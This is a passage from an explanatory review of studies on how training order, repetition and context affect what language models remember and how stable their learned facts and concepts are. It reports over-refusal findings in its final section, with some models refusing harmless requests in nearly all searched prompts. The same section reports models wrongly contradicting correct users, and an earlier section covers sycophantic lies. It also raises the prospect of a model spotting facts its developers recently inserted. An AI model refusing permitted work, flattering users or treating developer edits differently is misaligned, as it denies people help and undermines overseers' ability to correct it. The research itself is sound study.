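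The wording of later examples also affects how well a model retains earlier facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. When each fact was presented as the same statement in two fixed formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after training on all twenty. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

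The experiment trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, varying each stage separately to find out whether the earlier or the later examples made the difference. The table gives accuracy on the first fact after both stages.

| Training for the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
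| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The later examples accounted for almost all of the difference. Varied examples help a model use a fact in new ways, but here they did not protect that fact from the examples that followed.

The model often retained part of what it had learned about a fact even when it could no longer answer questions about it. After all twenty rounds of repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had initially learned. In the median case, a plain statement of the fact still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training.

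### Forgetting during pretraining

Forgetting also happens during ordinary pretraining, where most of the text between two mentions of a fact is unrelated to it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, and training then continued for 1,500 steps without them. The probability of the right answer rose sharply after each appearance and then fell.

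Chang and colleagues measured how much of the total gain in log-probability remained. It fell roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps:

share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, a was about 0.25 when the ten passages were identical, so the model lost about a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. With paraphrased passages, a was slightly lower, at 0.21 for sentences copied from the original passage and 0.23 for rewordings of them.

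The formula describes a logarithmic decline, although Chang and colleagues call it a power law. The difference matters because they estimate a learnability threshold from the point where the decline reaches zero, which a power law never does. If the gap between two mentions of a fact is longer than this threshold, the model loses everything it gained from one mention before the next arrives, and training for longer doesn't help.

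For the midway checkpoint, the line for direct recall and rewordings crosses zero after roughly 100 billion tokens. If a 2-trillion-token corpus mentions Edda Varley ten times at even intervals, the mentions are 200 billion tokens apart and the model should never learn her birthplace. With fifty mentions, the gaps shrink to 40 billion tokens and the gains can accumulate. On this account, whether the model learns a fact depends on how often the fact recurs, and the total number of mentions is not enough to predict it.

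The threshold is an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues followed the decline for only about 6 billion tokens after the last passage. If forgetting slows down later, rare facts could still accumulate. They also measured probabilities, not generated answers, and warn that the real threshold probably varies between facts. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated threshold fell sharply, to a few billion tokens.

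### Choosing when to repeat an example

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that a model can generate the old examples itself. They trained a small transformer on four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Without replay, it forgot each task as it learned the next. It retained them all when, before each new stage, it generated examples of the old tasks and then trained on these alongside the new data.

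Replay can be more effective if it accounts for which examples the model is forgetting. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that people use with flashcards. The gap before an example's next review grows each time the model predicts it well, for instance from 1 step to 6, 15 and 38, and returns to 1 step when the model predicts it badly.

Researchers updated two models with recent changes to Wikipedia. In the runs with replay, old articles were meant to make up 20% of each batch. The table gives accuracy on questions about the old articles.

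| Training | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Old examples chosen at random | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Hardest old examples first | 27.4% | Not run |
| Scheduled reviews | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Choosing the hardest examples did little better than choosing at random, so the schedule's benefit did not come simply from extra practice on difficult text. But the comparison between schedules is inexact, because the scheduler could use old examples when no new one was due, and the actual share of old text may therefore have differed from 20%.

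The TinyLlama scores probably also overstate how many facts the model lost. The questions follow the format of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, on which guessing scores 25%. A score of 11.7% suggests that the model had trouble answering in the required format. Scheduling helped the larger model by only 5.4 points.

### Mixing facts with questions

Order can also determine whether a model can use a fact it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that mixing biographies and questions from the start worked much better than training on all the biographies first. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, investigated why by fine-tuning three pretrained models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters. They followed the same design with 10,000 invented people and tested the models on the half whose questions were not in the training data.

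Models given mixed training scored over 38 points higher than models trained in two stages, although both had learned the biographies equally well. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to read answers from the representations of questions, then applied it to the representations of biographies. In the two-stage models, the probe could recover many facts from the biographies but not from the matching questions.

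Their explanation is that in mixed training, the same parameters have to lower the loss on biographies and questions at the same time. For facts that the model later recalled correctly, the gradients from the two formats pointed in nearly the same direction throughout mixed training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 1. In two-stage training, the similarity stayed below 0.7 even after training on the questions began.

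The models also relied on different parts of the biographies. In a mixed-training Llama model, a classifier that predicted a person's job from only the name and the words introducing the job was 81.6% as accurate as one that used all the preceding text, compared with 47.8% in the two-stage model. The two-stage model had therefore tied the job to the rest of the biography, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model had.

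Zhang and colleagues also report that a similarity threshold separates facts the model recalls from those it fails to recall. They chose the directions for measuring similarity partly by how well those directions distinguished the two groups, which weakens this evidence. They did not alter the representations to see whether recall changed, and none of their facts conflicted.

### Changing facts in date order

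When a fact changes over time, the order of the documents affects whether a model learns to use the date. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) invented 25,000 people and gave each 1,000 records dated between 2000 and 2024. Birthplaces stayed the same, but employers changed often. They trained one model on each person's records in date order and another on the same records shuffled.

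When the records stated the year, the model trained on shuffled records learned to use it and could answer questions about any period. The model trained in chronological order did well on the period it had just trained on but forgot earlier ones, and this repeated on every pass through the data.

The cross-entropy loss explains the difference. In shuffled data, the year predicts which employer a record will name, so using it lowers the loss. In chronological data, neighbouring records almost always name the same employer, so the model can predict the next employer without the year, and learning to use the year would lower the loss very little.

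The same contradictory records can therefore teach a context-dependent meaning in one order and a series of temporary meanings in the other. However, the chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than the shuffled ones to learn a corrected fact or a fact about a new person. Their initial gradients were larger, so each step changed the answer more.

Large language models do not reliably give the newest answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) covers 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. No model's answers implied a consistent year, and the implied years were often well before the end of the training data.

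### An internal trace of training order

A model might still have some information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this in *Fresh in Memory*. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and divided the aliases into six groups. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group at a time, with five passes through each group's data. They then asked the model a new kind of question about every alias and recorded its activations.

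When projected onto a suitable plane, the average activations for each group, called centroids, lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose the horizontal axis to run between the first and last groups, which determined the positions of those two but not the order of the middle four. Most other pairs of groups gave an axis with the same order. The lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were also nearly parallel.

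The groups' activations overlapped, so the order of the averages does not show that anyone could date a single alias from its activations. But a probe distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not trained on, though it was less accurate for neighbouring groups.

When the model trained on an early group again, that group moved to the recent end of the line, so the trace mainly reflects the latest exposure. But recency doesn't fully explain the trace. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs (passes through the data) with all six groups mixed together, so that it had seen every group equally recently. The probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of its activations did not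 explain most of the signal either.

A model that could use this trace might prefer the newer of two conflicting facts. It might also recognise facts that developers had recently inserted and treat them differently from older ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to report which of two training stages an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time for aliases not used in that fine-tuning. They do not show that a model uses the trace without such training, and they leave conflicting facts to future work.

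Another of their experiments suggests that conflicting claims would be harder to date. The main trace indicates when an alias appeared in training, but if the first stage linked a person to city A and the last linked them to city B, the model would need to date each claim separately. In the closest test, each alias appeared in two stages, with different questions in each. A probe identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal vanished after mixed training.

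### Sudden switches during pretraining

So far, order has mattered because the examples differed systematically between stages. Developers usually shuffle pretraining data, which should make it similar throughout. Yet Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that some behaviours change abruptly between checkpoints even with shuffled data. They studied two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, using six tests that set a shallow pattern against a more general solution.

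| Test | Shallow response | General response |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers: examples in the prompt label good reviews negative and bad ones positive | Keep the usual labels | Follow the reversed labels |
| Repeated answers: every example has the same answer | Repeat that answer | Solve the new problem |
| Successive answers: the examples' answers run 1, 2, 3 | Answer 4 | Solve the new problem |
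| True or false: the examples are obvious, the test claim is surprising | Judge by what sounds true | Judge by what is true |
| Intuitive answers: a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more | The ball costs 10 cents | The ball costs 5 cents |
| Personal facts: the prompt lists details about an unnamed historical figure | Treat them as unconnected | Work out who it is and answer further questions |

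In one version of the successive-answers test, the examples are simple sums whose answers rise by one each time. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on it after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Similar switches appeared in the other tests and in Apertus. The smaller OLMo3 model often gave the shallow response throughout.

This is an unsettled meaning, like the oscillation in Qin and colleagues' small grammar models, but it occurred in a large model already trained on trillions of tokens.

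Wen and colleagues checked whether the switches were an artefact of measurement. Scores on ten common datasets were stable, whereas noisy evaluations should have made those scores fluctuate too. The researchers averaged their main results over four random choices of prompt examples. Most of the tests compare the probabilities of set answers directly, so problems with the format of generated text cannot explain the switches.

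Accuracy counts only the top answer, so Wen and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the shallow one. The switches still appeared, so they don't come only from two nearly equal answers swapping ranks.

The switching could also come from random fluctuation between training steps. They trained a checkpoint for a single step on randomly chosen documents, and the probabilities hardly changed, even with a small batch and a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints, which should cancel short-lived fluctuations, reduced the switching but did not eliminate it. These tests are stronger evidence against step-to-step fluctuation than against slower random drift, which could build up over the 20 billion tokens between neighbouring checkpoints in the 81% to 0% example.

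The model can switch on one dataset without switching on another. A checkpoint that followed reversed labels on one set of film reviews did not always do so on another, and the correlation between the two was only 0.43. The correlation between film reviews and topic labels was close to zero. Behaviour on paraphrases of the same dataset did switch together, which suggests each switch involves particular patterns in the prompt.

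### Selecting data to steady the model

If the data in each stretch of pretraining affect which response wins, choosing the data should make the behaviour steadier. Wen and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections from its original training data:

- The first was a random sample, and the model kept switching.
- The second came from data that had strengthened the shallow response in the original run, and the model settled on that response.
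- The third came from data that had strengthened the general response, and the model settled on solving the problems.

This is better evidence than the switches that the data affects behaviour, because the experimenters changed the data and the behaviour changed as a result. Wen and colleagues call the experiment small and preliminary, and it covers only the test with answers that rise by one. It also doesn't show what the useful documents had in common. The result is puzzling because billions of tokens of shuffled text should differ little on average from the next few billion. Either small differences matter a great deal, or the result needs repeating with more checkpoints and tests.

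The choice of checkpoint still affected scores after further training. Wen and colleagues picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

### Is limited capacity the cause?

Wen and colleagues suggest that the switches come from competition for capacity. A model has a limited number of parameters, so circuits for general solutions must compete with shallow ones that formed early in training, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which circuits win. This is a conjecture, because they measured the switching but did not identify the competing circuits or show that a shortage of capacity causes it.

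The larger models gave the general response more often, which fits the conjecture. But they still switched when the tasks were harder, and larger models differ from smaller ones in other ways besides spare capacity.

Marek and colleagues provide separate evidence that capacity can limit what a model retains. They trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly in English, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with replay, the model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English.

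OLMo3-32B had seen only about 70 tokens per parameter when its score fell to 0%, far fewer than Marek and colleagues' saturated model had. A general shortage of capacity therefore seems an unlikely cause, although particular circuits could still compete for the same parameters. Palit and colleagues' results suggest that a shared shift in the representations may instead temporarily hide the general solution without erasing it. Their method of removing one direction from the weight updates could help test this, but nobody has reported trying it on these checkpoints.

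## How brittle are learned concepts in large language models?

For most large language models, nobody outside the developer can count the training documents behind an answer. Researchers can still disturb a trained model and check whether its answers change. If a model has a stable meaning for "Surat", a city in India, an unrelated paragraph or a typo should not change where it places the city. Large models often fail such tests, though some apparent failures come from the measuring tools.

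### A hundred invented facts in the prompt

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how easily a model stops accepting true statements. Their July 2026 revision covers 21 open models with roughly 3 to 72 billion parameters, and three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. The statements were of four kinds:

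| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is located in India |
| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic |
| Fictional | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean |
| Invented | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates |

Bikini Bottom is the setting of a popular cartoon, so the models were probably trained on text about it. A program generated names like Norminsk by imitating the letter patterns of existing names, and the researchers discarded any that matched something real. One set of invented names imitates real names and another imitates fictional ones, so spelling alone is less likely to explain the results.

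In the prompt test, a model reads a true statement and chooses whether it is true, false or neither. It then answers again after a list of 100 statements of one kind. The retraction rate is the share of accepted truths that it gives up:

retraction rate = true statements accepted before but not after ÷ true statements accepted before

Suppose a model accepts 400 of 500 true statements when they are presented alone. When 100 invented statements precede them, it no longer accepts 204 of those 400, so the retraction rate is 204/400, or 51%. If it now accepts 30 statements it had rejected, the retraction rate stays the same because these gains are counted separately.

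The table gives the median rate across the models.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The gap between invented and fictional statements was smaller for medicines. As a control, Dies and colleagues filled the prompt with true statements about the other two subjects. The invented statements often caused more retractions than these did. The ranking stayed mostly the same with 20 or 50 statements instead of 100. A long list before the question therefore can't explain the whole effect.

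The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the retraction rate counts both "false" and "neither true nor false" as retractions. After 100 claims about places that don't exist, a model might answer "neither true nor false" because the questions now seem to be about fiction. It would then be reading the question differently, but might still place Surat where it did before.

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. They could not search the training data, so they inferred familiarity from how they built the statements. As a check, they measured the probability each model gave to the key words. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this averaged 0.236 in true statements about cities, 0.167 in fictional ones and about 0.02 in invented ones. These probabilities show that the invented names are hard to predict, but they do not measure how often the model saw the words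 in training.

Invented statements also carry less meaning than fictional ones. "Snozzberry is a type of berry" ends in a familiar category, while "Dostab is a scencer" contains no known noun. Either unfamiliarity or meaninglessness could cause the extra retractions, so the result is an association, the term used in the paper's title.

### Which truths gave way?

Dies and colleagues grouped the retracted statements by their activations to find out what they had in common. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, label each group by comparing it with nearby statements that had held, then merged the labels by hand. Rare words such as "ptomaine" and "nard" were a theme in 15 of the 21 models, which is consistent with models' weaker recall of rare facts. Technical terms were a theme in 12 models, as were borderline categories, such as whether a violin is a string. Ambiguous names, such as Lima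 for the city in Ohio, were a theme in 10, as were medical claims that need a qualification, such as one about morphine for colic.

These themes are plausible, but Claude was told to look for ambiguity, technicality and rarity, among other patterns. A fairer test would be to rate every statement for rarity and ambiguity beforehand, then check whether the ratings predict which statements a model retracts.

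### Irrelevant text with no facts in it

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) preceded each question with 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, which, unlike a list of invented facts, contain no claims. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, mostly without step-by-step reasoning, and sampled 20 answers to each question with the strings and 20 without.

Average accuracy barely changed for most models, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If accuracy on one question falls from 80% to 40% and accuracy on another rises from 40% to 80%, the average change is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured what they call instability, the average size of the changes regardless of direction, which is 40 points in this example. They also measured worst-tail degradation, the average drop in accuracy on the tenth of questions with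 the largest drops. From both measures, they subtracted the amount that random sampling alone would produce.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, comes closest to testing the stability of stored facts:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
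| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5% | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral-Large-3 lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on average, but more than half its accuracy on its worst tenth of questions. Its answers to those questions count as unsettled under the definitions used so far, because random letters are no reason to change an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, most of the new errors that Zhang and colleagues examined in GPT-5.4 were calculation mistakes, which are weaker evidence about the meaning of a concept.

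Each model's answers changed on different questions. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and ambiguous wording did not predict which answers would change. A model's uncertainty predicted the changes better, as its answers changed more on questions it already answered inconsistently. The correlation between uncertainty and change was 0.21 when they were measured on separate samples.

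The association between uncertainty and fragility remained when Zhang and colleagues measured changes in log-odds, a scale that removes the extra sensitivity of split answers to small disturbances. That sensitivity therefore can't be the only reason uncertain answers are fragile.

When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step before answering, its instability fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points on SimpleQA and from 4.3 to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro.

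Zhang and colleagues also tracked this instability through training, using OLMo-3's public checkpoints. It grew during pretraining as accuracy improved, and rose again with fine-tuning on example conversations. They then compared three versions of the model trained from the same checkpoint on different data. Instability was 5.2 points after a mixture of mathematics and code, 6.5 after a mixture rich in questions and answers, and 6.9 after the developers' final mixture. This is some evidence that the training mixture affects instability, but the mixtures differed in many ways and nobody has isolated which difference is responsible.

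### Relabelling a truth probe

A model's answers can change because it treats the question differently, so several groups have examined its activations instead. Dies and colleagues' other test used a truth probe, which separates the activations of true statements from those of all other statements. They trained a baseline probe, then retrained it with one kind of fictional or invented statement labelled as true. A true statement counts as retracted if the baseline probe classified it as true but the retrained probe does not.

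This test doesn't change the language model's weights or its activations for each statement. It measures how clearly true statements are separated from the others, and a low rate means that the boundary can move without losing many true statements.

The median rates were small, below 8% throughout. Pooling the published counts for all 21 models gives these rates:

| Added to the "true" side | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
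|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The last row is the noise control, random numbers with the same averages and spread as real activations. For medicines, the noise displaced as many true statements as invented statements did, and for cities it displaced about twice as many. Fictional statements also displaced more than invented ones for cities, the reverse of the prompt result. Dies and colleagues describe the two tests as broadly aligned, but the idea that unfamiliar statements are especially disruptive rests on the prompt results, and the probe results give it little support.

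### Typos, Yoda and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model still separates true from false when the same statement looks different. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained a new probe on each altered set, so a low score cannot simply be due to the probe's lack of training on such text.

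They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also measured each set's perplexity, which rises with the model's average loss per token and so indicates how unusual the text is for that model. For OLMo, whose training data are public, perplexity was closely related to how often the word sequences occurred in them.

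Every method tested on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. Scores fell as alterations made the text more unusual, both on these statements and on three harder datasets. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of the models tested, while Gemma-3 4B had almost none. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form, so a correct benchmark answer does not guarantee that the representation behind it is robust.

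Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording. Typos are weaker evidence for this than translation or word order, because a model could have stable knowledge about Paris but fail to recognise "Pairs" as a misspelling of it. Translation lowered the scores more than the perplexity of the translated text predicted, which fits the barrier between languages that Gaber and colleagues found.

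Sociology and marketing were robust, while world history deteriorated sharply. Topics with more predictable text were not reliably more robust, and Haller and colleagues infer that more numerous and varied examples may do little for robustness. The controlled biography experiments contradict this, since whether a model could use a fact there depended on whether it had trained on varied wordings of it. Average perplexity, the measure of predictability, can't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't show how many wordings of each fact the model trained on. A topic's sentences may be very predictable because the corpus repeats the same few phrasings.

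### When the probe is at fault

A probe's failure on negated statements does not necessarily mean that the model has failed. Earlier researchers trained probes on statements such as "Paris is in France" and found that the probes failed on statements containing "not". Haller and colleagues then trained a non-linear probe on the negated statements themselves, and it did as well as on the originals, so the activations still separated true from false and the earlier probes had been using the wrong feature.

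Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested truth probes across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, its AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

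An AUC of 0 shows that the probe found a signal, because a probe that found nothing would score 0.5. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and a direction for truth in general accounted for about 10%. The general direction became dominant only in later layers, so someone who probed only an early layer would conclude that the model's concept of truth fails on negated statements.

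The best layer also depends on the task. Truth became readable in early layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for sums and for claims that require counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. The competition between two stored versions of a fact may also become visible only near a model's output.

A probe's method can also create instability. Dies and colleagues repeated their relabelling test with a Mass-Mean probe, whose direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Adding random activations to the "true" side shifts that average substantially. Pooled over the models, the retraction rate was 40% for cities, 54% for medicines and 79% for word definitions, compared with 2% to 5% for their main probe. Dies and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the Mass-Mean probe because the activations were identical for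 both probes.

A probe may also be too narrow. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they did hardly better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, including the lies. The activations therefore contained a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

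Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction were worse at detecting sycophantic lies in the chat version of Llama-70B (AUC 0.62) than in the base version (0.74). Post-training can therefore change how a model's representations of truth relate to each other, even if the information remains available.

Even a successful probe can recover information from a model's activations that plays little part in producing its answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along the general truth direction, the model's answers became slightly worse, though pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth did improve them.

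### Truth over a conversation

A probe that works at the start of a conversation may give reversed results a few exchanges later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers put yes-or-no questions to Gemma 3 27B, supplied both possible answers, and trained a probe to distinguish the factual answer. They then measured the margin:

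margin = probe score of the factual answer − probe score of the other answer

The margins were summed over a set of questions. A total near zero would mean that the probe does not separate true answers from false ones, and a negative total would mean that it scores the false answers higher overall.

In a warm-up test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers, and the margin became negative. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained another on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. This second probe gave the right result in both settings.

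They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the model talks about being conscious and one in which it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and calls itself a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed positive. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it reversed. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after a conversation on the topic |
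|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation, so the model's ability to distinguish true from false was largely intact.

The change follows a cue, so the meaning looks more context-dependent than unsettled. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and that its underlying knowledge may be intact.

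Larger models changed more. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version barely changed. However, the experiments used few conversations, most of them extreme, and do not show that the direction found by the probe causes the model's answers.

### Does a moving representation mean an unstable concept?

Activations can move without any change in how concepts relate to one another. Suppose a probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above 0, and that true statements score 1 and false ones score −1. If a new context adds 3 to every score, the scores become 4 and 2, and the probe classifies every statement as true. The gap between true and false statements is still 2, so raising the threshold to 3 would separate them perfectly again.

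Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, give evidence that the real movements of words' representations between prompts are also orderly, though more complicated than one shift common to all words. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others about features such as category, typical situation or feelings. A word's displacement is its representation in one of these five prompts minus its representation in the neutral one.

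The words moved in varied directions, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in displacements. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

Hu and colleagues compared models with different internal coordinates by tabulating, for each model, how similar every concept was to every other. Across 23 models from six families, the tables for matching layers were usually very similar. Words also moved in similar enough ways that the pattern of movement in one model helped predict how words not used in the fitting would move in another. When the pattern was scrambled, it no longer helped.

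They propose that concepts are stable because their relations stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. This is a good reply to the view that any movement shows a fluid meaning. But the claim about stability requires one model's relations to persist across contexts, and their main comparisons are between different models in the same context. Agreement between models supports the claim only indirectly. Their prompts also asked the model to consider different sides of a concept, but did not contradict anything it had learned.

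The reply does not explain all of Lampinen and colleagues' results. Adding the same amount to every score raises the factual and false answers equally, so it cannot make the margin between them negative. Reversing the whole representation space could make it negative, but that would also have reversed the basic science questions, which did not reverse. The answers on the conversation's topic changed in relation to other facts, and the answers the model gave changed with them.

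### Identical answers from different mechanisms

A model's answers can also stay the same while the way it computes them changes. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers with 26 million parameters to resolve contradictions within a prompt. For example, if a document names firm A as Edda Varley's employer five times and then firm B once, the correct answer is firm B, because it is the latest. In their data the latest value was also always the rarest, so a model could answer correctly by picking either the latest value or the rarest one.

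Liao and Liang used 25 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, and all 75 resulting models scored at least 99.9%. To find out which rule the models used, they changed four of the five mentions of firm A to firm B. Firm B was still the latest, but firm A was now the rarest, so a model that relied on rarity should have shifted towards A. With one combination of settings, the models shifted towards A in 9.8%, 47.7% or 97.7% of test documents, depending on the seed.

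More documents from a single run would not have revealed this variation, nor would an ordinary accuracy test. In one run, the preferred direction reversed thousands of steps after accuracy had reached 100%, with no visible change in the loss. As with Qin and colleagues' grammar models, the data allowed more than one outcome, and which one the model learned depended on the training run.

The data did determine when the models learned to look up the right employer. This took about 4,000 to 6,000 steps on average with three mentions of the old value, and about 400 with twelve. Liao and Liang conclude that the corpus determined when a mechanism appeared but not which mechanism it was. They had made the two rules agree in every document, but ordinary text may contain enough cases where the rules disagree to favour one of them.

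Models trained on ordinary text can also reach similar ability through different mechanisms. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in random seed. The best single attention head could produce the answer alone on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. Within runs, the smallest group of heads found to be sufficient for a task changed size in 106 of 161 cases between checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two points.

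## Does uneven or conflicting training also make a model's behaviour inconsistent?

Developers teach a model how to behave as well as facts, including when to refuse a request, when to correct the user and which values to put first. Most of this happens in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The examples that teach a model to refuse can be sparse, one-sided or contradictory, just like the documents that give Edda Varley's birthplace. Trained behaviour also depends on cues that nobody intended, and what a model learns in one setting may affect its behaviour only there or well beyond it.

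### Style as a cue for behaviour

Post-training data come in separate batches, such as one for coding, one for mathematics and one for when to refuse, each with its own sources and phrasing. The style of a prompt therefore helps predict the kind of reply, so using it lowers the loss, as it did with the formal and informal documents about Varley. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the resulting unintended habits "chunky post-training", which is also the title of their paper.

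One example comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model had the sum right, but something in the question had set off a habit of contradicting the user. When a parent who had locked a child in a room sent a worried message, the larger Opus 4.5 sometimes treated it as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

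To find such cases, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF, which needs no access to a model's parameters:

1. The researcher describes a failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right, and supplies a long list of features that a prompt can have, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a yes-or-no answer.
2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five of the features.
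3. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
4. The tool keeps the highest-scoring prompts, makes their features more likely in the next round and repeats the process, typically for up to 20 rounds.

The table gives the percentage of the 75 final results that showed the failure, for some of the models and behaviours tested.

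| Model | Unnecessary code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These figures show that prompts that cause the failures exist and are fairly easy to find. They don't show how often ordinary users meet the failures, because the tool searches for such prompts. Murray and colleagues also reworded the best 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. For most behaviours, the models still failed tens of per cent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording. The behaviour therefore looks more context-dependent than unsettled, since similar prompts keep producing the same kind of mistake.

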